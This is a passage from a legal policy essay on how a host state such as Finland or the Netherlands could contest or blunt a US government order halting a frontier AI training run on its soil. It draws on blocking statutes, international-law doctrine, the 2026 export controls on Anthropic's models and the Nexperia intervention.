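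Listing a US safety law would also raise a problem of consistency for the EU. The statute's preamble treats the extraterritorial laws on its list as breaches of international law. Göcke argues that the EU's recent sanctions on Russia are incompatible with its earlier position, although they still do not go as far as the American ones. If the EU listed a US safety law because it reached foreign subsidiaries, the US government would cite the duty of European parent companies to use their best efforts to restrain their own foreign subsidiaries.

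### Does a ban on obeying mean a duty to train?

Article 5 forbids a company to stop only if it does so because of a listed law. Under the Commission's 2018 guidance, European businesses may start, continue or end their dealings with Iran and Cuba as they see fit. A Finnish subsidiary could likewise end a training run because the model was disappointing, electricity had become too expensive or the test results had frightened its own engineers.

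In arrangement B, this makes the prohibition easy to avoid, because the parent controls most of the evidence about why the run stopped. The rule on proof in *Bank Melli* would put pressure on the subsidiary, but only if a Finnish authority or an injured customer took it to court.

It is also unclear what a court could do after finding a breach, beyond fining the subsidiary. Telekom could restore a telephone line with its own staff and equipment, but the subsidiary may be unable to restart the run without the parent's engineers. A host state that wanted the run to continue would need to order that directly.

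The statute would be most useful in arrangement D after the US customer had left. Suppose a Finnish laboratory signed a contract to use the machines for a similar model, and the US government ordered the operator to refuse. Because the operator is an EU company and the laboratory would have a contract to enforce, a court could order the operator to supply the computing. If the operator lost access to American chips as a result, it would have a serious argument that the loss was disproportionate.

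### How American courts treat conflicting commands

A company that kept training might have to defend itself in the United States, where it could argue that foreign law gave it no choice, a defence known in American law as foreign state compulsion. The defence succeeded in a federal court in Delaware in *Interamerican Refining v Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). A refiner had accused oil companies of an unlawful boycott. The companies had refused to supply it because the Venezuelan government had forbidden the sales.

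American judges have given blocking laws less weight. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to hand over evidence even if doing so broke a French law. The Court chose to weigh the interests of both countries in each case. An American court could therefore penalize a French company for obeying French law.

*United States v Brodie* (2001), a prosecution over sales to Cuba, is closer to the case of a halt order. The defendants worked for a Pennsylvania chemicals group that had sold to Cuba through foreign affiliates. They argued that Canadian, British and EU law forbade compliance with the American embargo. The court refused to dismiss the charges, partly because those laws did not force anyone to sell to Cuba. An AI company that relied on the Blocking Statute would get the same answer, because it could have stopped the training run for its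 own reasons without breaking EU law.

Chinese vitamin makers did better because a US appeals court concluded that Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. American buyers had accused them of fixing the price of vitamin C and won about $147 million at trial. The appeals court overturned that judgment in 2021 out of respect for China.

Under the general approach in the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a US court may excuse a violation or reduce the penalty, where the relevant statute allows, if foreign law compelled the violation, the company was likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying that law, and it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. A modest Finnish fine might not be severe enough. To show good faith, the company could ask the Commission for an exemption and the US government for more time. Privately inviting Finland to forbid the halt would damage the company's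 case. The US government accused Dresser of similar conduct in 1982.

The parent would have more trouble with this defence than the subsidiary would. EU law would not bind the parent, so it could hardly claim that Finland had compelled it to keep paying for the run. It could argue only that it had used all its powers to stop the run and that the Finnish directors had lawfully refused. Congress could also exclude the defence in the act that authorised halt orders.

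### China and the Gulf

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 that do not list the foreign laws they cover. Chinese persons and companies must report a foreign restriction within 30 days, and the government can then issue an order forbidding compliance or grant exemptions. A company harmed by another's compliance with the restriction can sue in a Chinese court. The rules cover a subsidiary formed in China even if Americans own it.

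This procedure could be faster than the EU's, but the rules are aimed at foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with a *third* country. An American order to a training site in China would not qualify unless the site served customers elsewhere. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, gives the government broader grounds to forbid companies from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations.

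The United Arab Emirates appears to have no general blocking law. If it passed one for Stargate UAE, the law would mainly apply to the planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle. As US companies, they would also be subject to a US halt order, and if they defied it, the site could lose its US licences for further chips.

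## Stopping a foreign site from inside the United States

The rule against enforcing law on another state's territory bars US marshals from switching off machines in a Finnish data hall without Finland's consent. But the US government can compel engineers in California to end a training run in Finland remotely, without sending any official abroad. It is less clear that the rule covers this.

Whether a host state could contest the halt depends on who stops the training and how. A parent company could withdraw passwords or software that the training run needs, or an outside supplier could stop its service. The US government could also interfere with the machines directly.

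### The parent withdraws access

A foreign training run usually depends on the parent's code, data and credentials (login accounts and keys). When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and software handled nearly all the restarts. If the parent only called its engineers home, a run might therefore continue for some time. If it also cancelled the credentials the restart software used, the run would probably end at the next serious fault, perhaps within hours.

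The United States and Finland would disagree about whether the enforcement rule depends on where a state applies compulsion, which here is California, or, as Finland would say, on where the compelled act takes effect.

Government practice mostly favours the American reading. In 2015 Belgium's highest court upheld a fine on Yahoo, an American company with no office in Belgium, for refusing to give a Belgian prosecutor data about its users. The court reasoned that the demand did not require any Belgian official to act abroad. Since 2018 the US CLOUD Act has required American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. An EU regulation that took effect in August 2026 takes a similar approach to criminal evidence. Finland would therefore struggle to argue that a state enforces its law abroad whenever it orders a company at home to operate computers in another country remotely.

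Finland could reply that copying an email leaves the original in place, whereas ending a training run changes what happens at the site. That difference is real, but a parent that cancels its own software licence or its own engineers' accounts is only withholding something that belongs to it. If the United States may lawfully order the parent to do that, the order does not become unlawful just because the parent carries it out remotely.

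### When a company's act counts as the state's

Finland might instead argue that the parent was acting for the US government. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, much of which courts treat as customary law, attribute private conduct to a state if the person acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that giving the Contra rebels money, weapons and training did not make all their acts attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels broke the law.

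A halt order that names the company, the model and the site is about as specific as an instruction can be. A US lawyer would answer that a company obeying a regulator acts for itself, to avoid a penalty, and that otherwise every factory that fitted a filter to comply with environmental law would be acting for the state. This argument is strong if the order is made under a general safety law, but weaker if officials choose when training stops and dictate the technical steps.

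Even if Finland proved that the parent company's act was attributable to the United States, it would still need to show that the act would have been unlawful if a US official had performed it, because attribution only changes who is responsible. A US agency that owned a software licence could presumably cancel it without breaching Finland's rights, so Finland would gain little by attributing the parent's cancellation to the agency.

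A stop command is a harder case. In arrangement B, the machines belong to the Finnish subsidiary, which has allowed the parent to log in. If a US official typed the command to carry out a US order, Finland could say that the official had enforced American law in Finland, and the subsidiary's permission would not necessarily defeat that objection. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, to which both countries belong, lets police obtain computer data stored in another member state with the consent of a person entitled to disclose it, but this rule does not mention stopping machines. If the parent typed the same command on detailed US instructions, Finland could argue that this should be treated the same way. The US government would therefore be wiser to order the parent to withdraw its own code and credentials than to dictate the commands it sends to the Finnish machines.

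### Non-intervention

International law also forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs. Under *Nicaragua*, an intervention is unlawful only if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that the other state may decide freely, such as its economic policy.

Finland could probably satisfy the first requirement, because it is generally free to decide which industries to permit, subject to EU law and its other obligations. Coercion would be harder to show, because a halt order coerces a company rather than Finland. Finland could reply that the order deprives it of control over a decision it has already made, by making its permission to train worthless. But permitting a foreign firm to train a model does not give Finland a right to have the firm do so.

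*Nicaragua* also makes the argument harder to win. Besides supporting the rebels, the United States had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a general trade embargo. The judges did not consider these economic measures a breach of the customary rule against intervention. If an embargo on a whole country was not intervention, one company's withdrawal from one data centre is unlikely to count as intervention. Finland would have a stronger case if Washington used the halt to pressure the Finnish government into something, such as changing its AI law, or if the model was for the Finnish armed forces.

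### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The closest precedent is the order that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It concerned access to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, and did not stop a training run abroad. But it shows how quickly the US government can stop a service worldwide by sending an order to one American company.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, three days after the models' release. The government told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check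 nationality in real time.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, by which Commerce confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. American lawyers disputed whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export, and one company sued on 23 June.

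A host state could cite the export rules' definition of a foreign person, which, according to the Harvard Law Review, includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. A Finnish subsidiary would therefore count as foreign even if Americans owned every share. The definition applies only to export rules, and Washington could argue that a company's nationality depends on why it is being determined. Still, it would be awkward for Washington to deny the subsidiary a model because it is foreign and then give it orders as if it were American.

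The same definition could let Washington stop a foreign training run without calling the measure a halt order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), by a law professor, argues that export law fits a model's weights much better than remote access, because the weights are the technology itself. According to the June letter lifting them, the controls on Anthropic had covered "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). If Commerce imposed similar controls on a model halfway through training in arrangement B, the parent could not send new code or weights to the Finnish company without a licence, and the run would probably stall.

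The US government would have a strong claim to control code leaving California. Its claim would be weaker for weights that the machines in Finland had already produced, since nobody had exported those from the United States. To control them, it would need to argue that they come from American technology, much as it does for foreign-made chips.

The government explained very little in June. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, considered the bypass serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS told Congress there had been no interagency review and that none was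 required. If Washington ordered a halt to foreign training in the same way, Finland could fairly object that it had no evidence to assess.

### How other governments responded

Two days after the order, the European Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. But he said that measures taken in response "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty. He objected to unequal treatment but did not say that the United States lacked jurisdiction.

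Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", he said, though he thought countries would be wrong not to diversify (Fortune, 2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. It also reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. In these responses, nobody accused the United States of breaking international law.

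A US lawyer could cite European governments' restraint in 2026 as acceptance, but it fits better with the rule that a state may decide what leaves its own territory. European governments made the same distinction in the Soviet pipeline dispute, when they raised legal objections only after Washington extended its export controls to companies in Europe. Their restraint in 2026 is therefore evidence that the United States may cut off an American service, but not that it may stop work a Finnish company does in Finland.

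The US government settled the matter with Anthropic. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to work on standards for later models. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The dispute had lasted less than three weeks, so a host government that wants to contest a similar order may have to act within days.

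### Suppliers that stop their service

In arrangement D, a Finnish operator may depend on American suppliers for cloud services, security updates or the software that links its chips. If the US government orders a supplier to stop, the analysis is much the same as when a parent company withdraws its own software. The supplier refuses further service, and Finland has no general right to receive it. The operator's main remedy is a claim under its contract.

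Microsoft's dealings with the International Criminal Court illustrate the risk. The United States sanctioned the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and denied ever suspending service to the Court as a whole. US sanctions generally forbade Americans to provide services to Khan. A company that applies a general ban to one customer is further from acting on a state's instructions than one that receives an order about a named model.

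Two months later Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, because the EU had sanctioned Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the suspension affected email and cloud services, and that Nayara said it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences. Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, in a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). On Nayara's account, then, the EU had not told Microsoft to suspend the services.

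Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for urgent relief against Microsoft's Indian company. The judge called on Microsoft to respond on 28 July, and by 30 July Microsoft had restored the services. He let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the trouble recurred. Nayara calls this a decision in its favour in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, but the court never ruled on whether EU sanctions could justify the suspension. The case suggests that a quick lawsuit can put pressure on a supplier with a large local business. But Microsoft would have had more reason to resist if Washington had directly ordered it to stop the services.

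Nayara did less well against the German software company SAP, whose Indian subsidiary had also suspended its services. The same court declined to grant urgent relief before receiving SAP's written reply, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. Nayara argued that its contract was with an Indian company, which EU sanctions did not bind. SAP India answered that it could not provide the services without its German parent's support, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*. A Finnish AI subsidiary could face the same difficulty, because it would still need its parent's software even if its Finnish nationality freed it from any duty to obey Washington.

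The wording of the contract may decide such cases. In June 2026 another Indian court, the Gauhati High Court, considered a bank's refusal to process payments connected with ships owned by an Iranian company under US sanctions. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), the court observed that foreign sanctions are not enforceable in India merely because they exist, but accepted the refusal partly because the contract documents required compliance with sanctions. A Finnish operator whose supply contract permits suspension under US export law would likewise have a weak claim against a supplier that suspended supply.

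A supplier goes further if it sends a command that disables machines the operator owns. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with a computer system "without right", and a US order would not ordinarily create such a right in Finland. Attributing the supplier's conduct to the United States would also be more useful to Finland here. If the US government instructed the supplier to disable Finnish property, Finland could hold the United States responsible for an act that US officials could not lawfully have performed in Finland themselves.

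### If US officials disable the machines themselves

The US government might break into the site's network and stop the run, or delete the weights so that nobody could steal them. Finland's objection would be strongest in this case. Attribution would be simple, because a state is responsible for its own agencies, and the operation would apply American power directly to property in Finland.

In an early precedent from 2000, FBI agents in Seattle obtained the passwords of two Russian hackers and downloaded evidence from computers in Russia. An American judge allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, but Russia's security service charged one of the agents with illegal access in 2002. In a much larger remote search, during a 2015 investigation into child abuse images, the FBI used software that identified more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Most governments did not protest publicly, perhaps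 because they also wanted to catch the offenders. They would have less reason to keep quiet about an operation against a lawful business.

States disagree about whether a remote operation can breach sovereignty when it is too mild to count as intervention. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty imposes any rule on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Finland took the opposite view in 2020, that sovereignty is a binding rule that applies in cyberspace. The United States accepts that an operation on computers in another country may sometimes be unlawful, but denies that every such operation is.

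Those who accept the rule disagree about how much harm it requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law and cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that physical damage could breach sovereignty and that loss of function sometimes could. They did not agree on how much loss was enough. Pausing a training run might fall below the threshold if the machines still worked and the operator had a saved copy of the model. Deleting every copy would be much more serious, because it could destroy months of work.

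Finland could avoid much of this disagreement by relying on the older rule against enforcing one state's law in another's territory. If US officials disabled the machines to carry out a halt order, they would be enforcing American law in Finland, which is unlawful without Finland's consent even if the operation causes no damage. Washington might instead call the operation self-defence or an emergency measure against a dangerous model, but it would then have to justify it on those grounds, and a valid order under US law would not be enough.

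## What a host government could do on its own territory

A host government can act without first winning the argument about US jurisdiction. It has authority over the companies and buildings on its territory, so it could order that the site keep running, let a court replace the managers, or take the machines. The stronger measures usually have greater drawbacks, and none gives the host control over code, keys or engineers in California.

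### An order to keep working

A direction to continue goes further than a blocking law, because the company may not stop for reasons of its own either.

The Netherlands has an unusually broad power of this kind in its Goods Availability Act. As enacted in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), it lets a minister order anyone who holds goods not to alter them, move them or change how they are used without permission. The Act also covers intangible goods, so an order could probably apply to a model's weights as well as the chips. The minister can act in a day without going to court. If the company disobeys, the minister can have the order carried out at the company's expense and with its equipment, and its staff must help. People who deliberately disobey can go to prison for up to two years.

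The state must compensate the company for losses the order causes, and official commissions set the amount if they cannot agree. An AI subsidiary would presumably claim for electricity and wear on the chips, and perhaps for any US fine.

A minister may use the Act only to keep goods available in case of war, the danger of war or related emergencies. An unfinished AI model may not count as such a good, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the text contains few criteria and seems to leave the minister considerable discretion. Finland's Emergency Powers Act is harder to use, because the government and the president must first find that emergency conditions exist, and parliament can overturn the resulting decree. An American firm's decision to stop training would hardly qualify as an emergency.

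### Help from the courts

A customer or minority shareholder could ask a Finnish court for an injunction under the Code of Judicial Procedure. The applicant must show that it probably has a right against the company and that the company is likely to defeat that right. The court can then order the company to act, or forbid it from acting, under threat of a fine. In urgent cases the court can do this without hearing the company first, so an order might come within days.

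An injunction costs the Finnish state almost nothing, but the applicant normally has to provide security, must start the main case within a month, and must compensate the company for its losses if the claim fails. Stopping a frontier run for even a few days is expensive, as is continuing one, so a small customer might not dare to apply. In arrangement B, there may be nobody with a right to enforce.

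A host state could go further and have a court replace the subsidiary's managers. In the Netherlands, the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes inside companies, can suspend directors, appoint new ones and temporarily transfer the owner's shares to an administrator. The owner keeps the economic value of the shares, so the state does not ordinarily owe compensation. A French court appointed a temporary administrator on a similar basis in *Fruehauf*. Finland has no equivalent of the Enterprise Chamber, but its judges can put disputed property under a trustee.

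### State control and expropriation

After the invasion of Ukraine, Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Germany and Poland took over gas companies linked to Gazprom, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Germany took control of Rosneft's subsidiaries under its Energy Security Act, which lets the government run a critical energy company for up to six months at a time. The owner keeps its shares but cannot vote them. The government can act overnight and pays no purchase price, though it may have to fund the company to keep it operating. Germany spent billions of euros on Gazprom's former subsidiary and eventually nationalised it.

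The energy law would not cover a data centre, which uses electricity but does not supply it, so a government would need a new statute to take control of an AI site in the same way. German state control also left Rosneft's German subsidiaries exposed to US sanctions. When the United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025, the subsidiaries needed an exemption from Washington.

Expropriation takes the property itself. The Finnish constitution allows it for public needs, under an act of parliament and with full compensation. The ordinary procedure mainly concerns land and buildings and can take many months, so Finland would probably need special legislation to seize chips quickly. A requisition, which takes temporary use of property or services, can be much faster, as France showed with Dresser's compressors in 1982. In either case the American owner would expect the market value of what it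 had lost. At a large site that could be billions of dollars, for chips that lose value each year. The owner's government might also bring a claim under a treaty, as the United States did, unsuccessfully, in *ELSI*.

### How the Netherlands intervened at Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch authorities used a ministerial order and the Enterprise Chamber within a day of each other in the case of Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia is a Dutch company headquartered in Nijmegen, and its only shareholder, Yuching Holding, belongs to the Chinese firm Wingtech. In legal form it resembles the subsidiary in arrangement B, but its parent is Chinese instead of American.

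On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued the first order under the Goods Availability Act. He believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, was moving equipment, money and intellectual property to his own foreign company. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staffing for a year without the ministry's approval. Karremans told parliament that he had kept the order confidential until others disclosed it on 12 October. Nexperia could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in force during the challenge, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

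In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans described the state as a supervisor that could block harmful decisions, and said that normal production could and had to continue. He denied that the state had taken over the company. Finland would want a similar arrangement for an AI subsidiary. It would not need to run the site if it could forbid the company to change what the site was doing.

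Several Nexperia executives went to the Enterprise Chamber on 1 October, which suspended Zhang the same day. After a hearing, the court confirmed the suspension on 7 October, appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech loses control of Dutch chipmaker Nexperia after government freeze* (2025). Wingtech, which owned all of Nexperia's shares, had lost control of the company within a week. It appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that the first measures came "in a single day" and without a hearing, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

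The court acted to protect the company, and when it upheld the measures in February 2026, it said that the minister's order had played no role. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, one reason was a badly handled conflict of interest. That reason would not apply to an American parent that stopped a training run on its government's orders, because the parent would not be enriching itself. Another reason might apply. The court saw indications that Zhang had responded to coming sanctions by changing the company's strategy without internal consultation, and that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. A US firm that shut down its Finnish site without consulting the local board, after making promises to Helsinki, would be open to similar criticism.

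Caixin Global reports that the Dutch order covered all 30 of Nexperia's entities worldwide, and the 1952 Act expressly allows an order to require compliance outside the Netherlands. A Dutch minister was therefore restricting what a Dutch company's foreign subsidiaries could do with their own assets. This is awkward for European governments, because any US lawyer defending a halt order would mention it.

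### China's response

On 4 October China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where other plants cut, package and test them. The controls therefore left carmakers short of chips, and some customers stopped production.

Nexperia's Chinese business also stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. On 29 October, headquarters suspended direct wafer supplies to its plant in China, partly because the plant would not pay for them, according to TrendForce (2025). The dispute left the plant without those wafers and headquarters without the plant's capacity to process them.

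China relaxed its controls after Trump met Xi Jinping. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and kept only a duty to report transfers of equipment and knowledge. The Dutch government called China's steps "a show of goodwill" in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

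Wingtech then sued Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan (over $1 billion), alleging "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The phrase comes from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, so Wingtech was apparently using that law to punish the defendants for obeying the Dutch authorities. A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch company. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze concerned stakes in Chinese subsidiaries and did not affect its daily business. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others in the Netherlands, estimating its losses at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

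On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) puts the maximum fines at €300 million, based on Wingtech's filing. The court-appointed managers admitted that the Chinese subsidiaries had in effect separated from the group and that Wingtech controlled them. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

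The Dutch authorities could decide very quickly who ran the Dutch company, even though all its shares were foreign-owned. But after more than a year and several rulings, they still cannot enforce their decisions at a factory in China.

Finland would be in a weaker position than the Netherlands in one respect, because keeping a training run going would defy the United States, whereas Washington wanted Zhang removed from Nexperia. US officials had warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if he stayed, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), though the Dutch government says it decided on its own. The United States also controls more of what an AI site needs than China controlled of Nexperia's production.

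A data centre has one advantage over a chip company such as Nexperia, which needed wafers to cross borders every week, because a site full of chips can run for some time with what is already in the building.

### What a seized site would need

If Finland took control of the site in arrangement B and the US parent stopped cooperating, the new managers would find some of what they needed there.

| Needed for training | What Finland could probably secure | What might be missing |
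|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The latest saved copy, if the parent stored it on site | The keys to decrypt it |
| Software and data | Whatever is on the machines | Updates, data for later stages, and a licence to use the parent's code |
| Credentials | New administrator accounts for the local machines | Access to the parent's remote services |
| Staff | Technicians who live in Finland | The researchers in California who designed the run |
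| Spare parts | The stock in the warehouse | Replacement chips, which may need a US licence |
| Power | Electricity and cooling | Somebody to pay the bill |

The weights are the most likely obstacle. A careful AI company encrypts them to prevent theft, and the same encryption would keep a government from reading them. The managers could reset the machines and install their own software, but the saved copy would be useless without the keys. Resuming training properly would also require other saved data, such as the optimizer's state (the running record that the training software uses to adjust the weights) and the exact position in the training data.

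If they had all that, the run could probably continue for a while, but hardware faults would accumulate. Meta traced about three quarters of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A site that could not import chips would have to take replacements from its own racks and train on fewer chips, which would slow the run but not necessarily end it.

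Replacing the researchers would be harder. Finland has people who can run very large machines, since the European supercomputer LUMI is in Kajaani, and they could keep the site working. But they would know much less than the researchers about why the parent had chosen its settings, what to do if training became unstable, or how to carry out the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful and reasonably safe one.

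The United States has stopped the run because it thinks the model is dangerous. Finland would be continuing it without the people who know the model best, which matters for safety as well as for success. The Finnish assessment of the original project, even if correct, might not hold under new management. The government would also have to protect the weights from theft at a site whose security the parent had designed and perhaps partly operated from abroad.

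Saving the facility is much more realistic than saving the training run. Without any of the parent's secrets, the chips could train a Finnish laboratory's model, serve an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) or do scientific work. A few weeks' delay would cost rent but leave the building usable, so even a slow legal process could protect it. The run loses value much faster, because competitors keep advancing and the parent may restart its work elsewhere. A Finnish government that mainly cared about investment and computing capacity could let the run stop and insist on keeping the machines available.

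### Ownership rules for the next site

A host could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who may own a site. France has done this for cloud services that handle sensitive data. To get SecNumCloud certification from the French cybersecurity agency, a provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and such companies together may hold no more than 39 per cent. They also may not have a veto or appoint a majority of the board.

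The owners in arrangements A and B would fail this test. The joint venture in C could pass if the US firm held no more than 24 per cent and gave up its veto. The Finnish operator in D would meet the ownership limits, but its American customer could still stop the run.

Limits on foreign ownership don't remove dependence on American technology. In December 2025 France certified a service from S3NS, which is controlled by the French group Thales but runs on Google's cloud software. French control should make it hard for Washington to give S3NS orders, but S3NS would still lose Google's updates if Washington forbade Google to send them.

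The European Commission proposed wider rules on 3 June 2026 in its Cloud and AI Development Act. The act would create four assurance levels for public bodies to use when buying cloud services. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November.

Opinions differ on how much this would change. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that the CLOUD Act would make it legally impossible for any US provider to meet the standards. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, published by a technology industry association, also treats the proposal as a serious barrier. But Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects it to preserve the status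 quo, partly because a high legal threshold would exclude much of the public sector's work. Irion's analysis is more detailed, and if it is right, Tech Times' claim can apply only to the stricter levels. Either way, these provisions concern what public bodies buy, so they would not stop an American company from owning a Finnish data centre and training its own model there.

For a training site, Finland might get more from conditions on the investment than from a limit on share ownership. In return for land, permits or a grid connection, it could ask the US firm to keep a recent copy of the weights in Finland, leave the keys with a trustee there, and train local staff to restart a run. A frontier company would probably refuse to hand over the keys, since its weights are its most valuable secret and a second set of keys would make them easier to steal. It might agree to leave the machines in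 working order and keep paying for them during a halt, which would at least protect the facility.

Ownership rules also weaken Europe's argument about corporate nationality. European governments tell Washington that a company formed in Europe is European whoever owns its shares. But France's SecNumCloud certification excludes some of those companies because of who owns them, on the assumption that a foreign parent or its government could give them orders. A US lawyer could cite the French rules as proof that control matters more than where a company was formed.

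The two positions are compatible, though. France is setting conditions for a service on its own market, which does not require it to claim that the provider has American nationality. A government can believe that a subsidiary would probably obey an order from Washington and still deny that Washington has the right to give it.

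## Claims a host state could bring against the United States

To turn that denial into a legal claim, a host government needs a rule that the United States has broken and a forum that the United States has accepted. Finland has no obvious court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A treaty can also provide consent, but the 1934 US treaty with Finland has no clause sending disputes to the Court. The United States accepted such clauses in many of the friendship treaties it signed after the Second World War, including those with Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands.

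A case could reach a judge if, for example, the site in arrangement B were at Eemshaven in the northern Netherlands and its owner were a Dutch company with an American parent.

### Diplomatic protest

Any host government can at least protest a halt order by diplomatic note. A note will not restart training, but it prevents the United States from later citing the host's silence as acceptance. The note should expressly dispute US jurisdiction, even if the host privately agrees that the model is risky. When the United States cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, the European Commission's spokesperson complained of discrimination but did not dispute US jurisdiction.

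The United States would probably answer that it was regulating an American firm. The host state could realistically hope for an exemption, or for a delay while its own experts test the model.

The Netherlands could also use an older procedure. Verdragenbank's *Treaty between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the United States* lists a 1913 agreement to refer disputes to a permanent commission, which would investigate and report on them. The agreement has been in force since 1928, and the database shows no termination. The commission cannot bind either government, but it could suit a disagreement about how dangerous a model is. The United States and Chile used a similar treaty in the early 1990s to settle compensation for the murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier in Washington. The Dutch and American governments would probably have to appoint commissioners first, so they could not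 expect an answer during the training run.

### Does the 1956 treaty protect a Dutch company at home?

The US-Netherlands friendship treaty of 1956 is still in force, according to Verdragenbank's *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation*, which gives no termination date. Under Article XXV, disputes about the treaty go to the International Court of Justice if diplomacy fails. The subsidiary at Eemshaven is a Dutch company under the definition in *Netherlands Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty*. The United States may deny most of the treaty's benefits to a Dutch company controlled from a third country, but that exception doesn't cover one controlled by Americans.

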